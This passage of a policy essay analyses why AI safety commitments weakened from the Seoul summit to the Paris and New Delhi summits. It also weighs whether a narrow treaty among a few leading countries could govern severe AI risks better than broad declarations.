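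The host and its priorities also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment, announcing €109 billion for its own AI industry. According to RUSI, organisations had to present their work on security threats and companies' safety plans in hotels around the city, and the organisers relegated discussion of the international scientific report to a back room. A speaker at the opening dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Safety would have fared no better if a host with these priorities had held a narrow summit on investment.

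The United States had also changed presidents. In the RUSI commentary, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others underestimated how quickly political priorities were shifting. Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which had little to do with how many subjects France had put on the agenda.

The thresholds promised in Seoul also posed a technical problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for safety treaties, most of which set a threshold by the computation used to train a model. The proposed lower limits ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. It also describes testing for dangerous abilities as an immature science. Ministers would have struggled to agree on thresholds in nine months even if they had discussed nothing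 else.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of the New Delhi declaration circulated on 10 February, is the same in substance as the final text. Governments therefore didn't remove any safety commitments in the last days of bargaining, though they may have done so in earlier drafts.

The host's aims and the change in Washington probably explain more of the decline than the wider agenda does. But the wider agenda made it easier to drop safety, because leaders could still announce new platforms, networks and investments. They would have found it harder to present an empty statement as a success at a summit devoted to safety.

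In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" language of the earlier summits, which they saw as focused on existential threats. Someone who cares most about AI's effects on workers or consumers could reasonably prefer the Paris agenda, even though governments promised less about severe risks.

### What a small group can and cannot do

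Ó hÉigeartaigh favors a separate process for the severe risks. He thinks combining them with development and social harms would increase tension between the groups that care about each, and weaken the results for all of them. He also expects the United States to find a narrow agreement less threatening, because it would regulate only the most advanced models and not AI throughout society. The review of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues offers some support, since it found signs that treaties negotiated among fewer countries had larger effects.

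A narrow agreement can be much more demanding. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which auditors would examine models above a set amount of computation, and an international network of safety institutes could halt their development. Their study excludes effects on jobs, the environment and global inequality because the proposals they review don't apply to those issues. Such a treaty would offer little to a government that cares mainly about them.

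The first objection is that a small group's rules wouldn't apply in enough countries. A few governments could restrain most of the companies that train the most capable models today. But they couldn't control what people elsewhere do with a downloaded model, and a developer might move to a country that had not signed. The group would need the cooperation of countries that host large data centres, even if they trained no leading models.

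The second concerns legitimacy. Natorski observes that only a few states participate continuously in the most important work on AI governance. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at seven major initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Their governments may resent rules written without them, as India resented its place in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, and see them as a way for the leading AI countries to stay ahead. They would then have less reason to enforce those rules.

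Governments at the Seoul summit found one way to combine the two approaches. A small group of leaders agreed to connect their safety institutes, while a larger group of ministers adopted the broader statement. But the resulting network left out China, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but did not sign the Seoul texts, which contain the most specific terms on severe risks.
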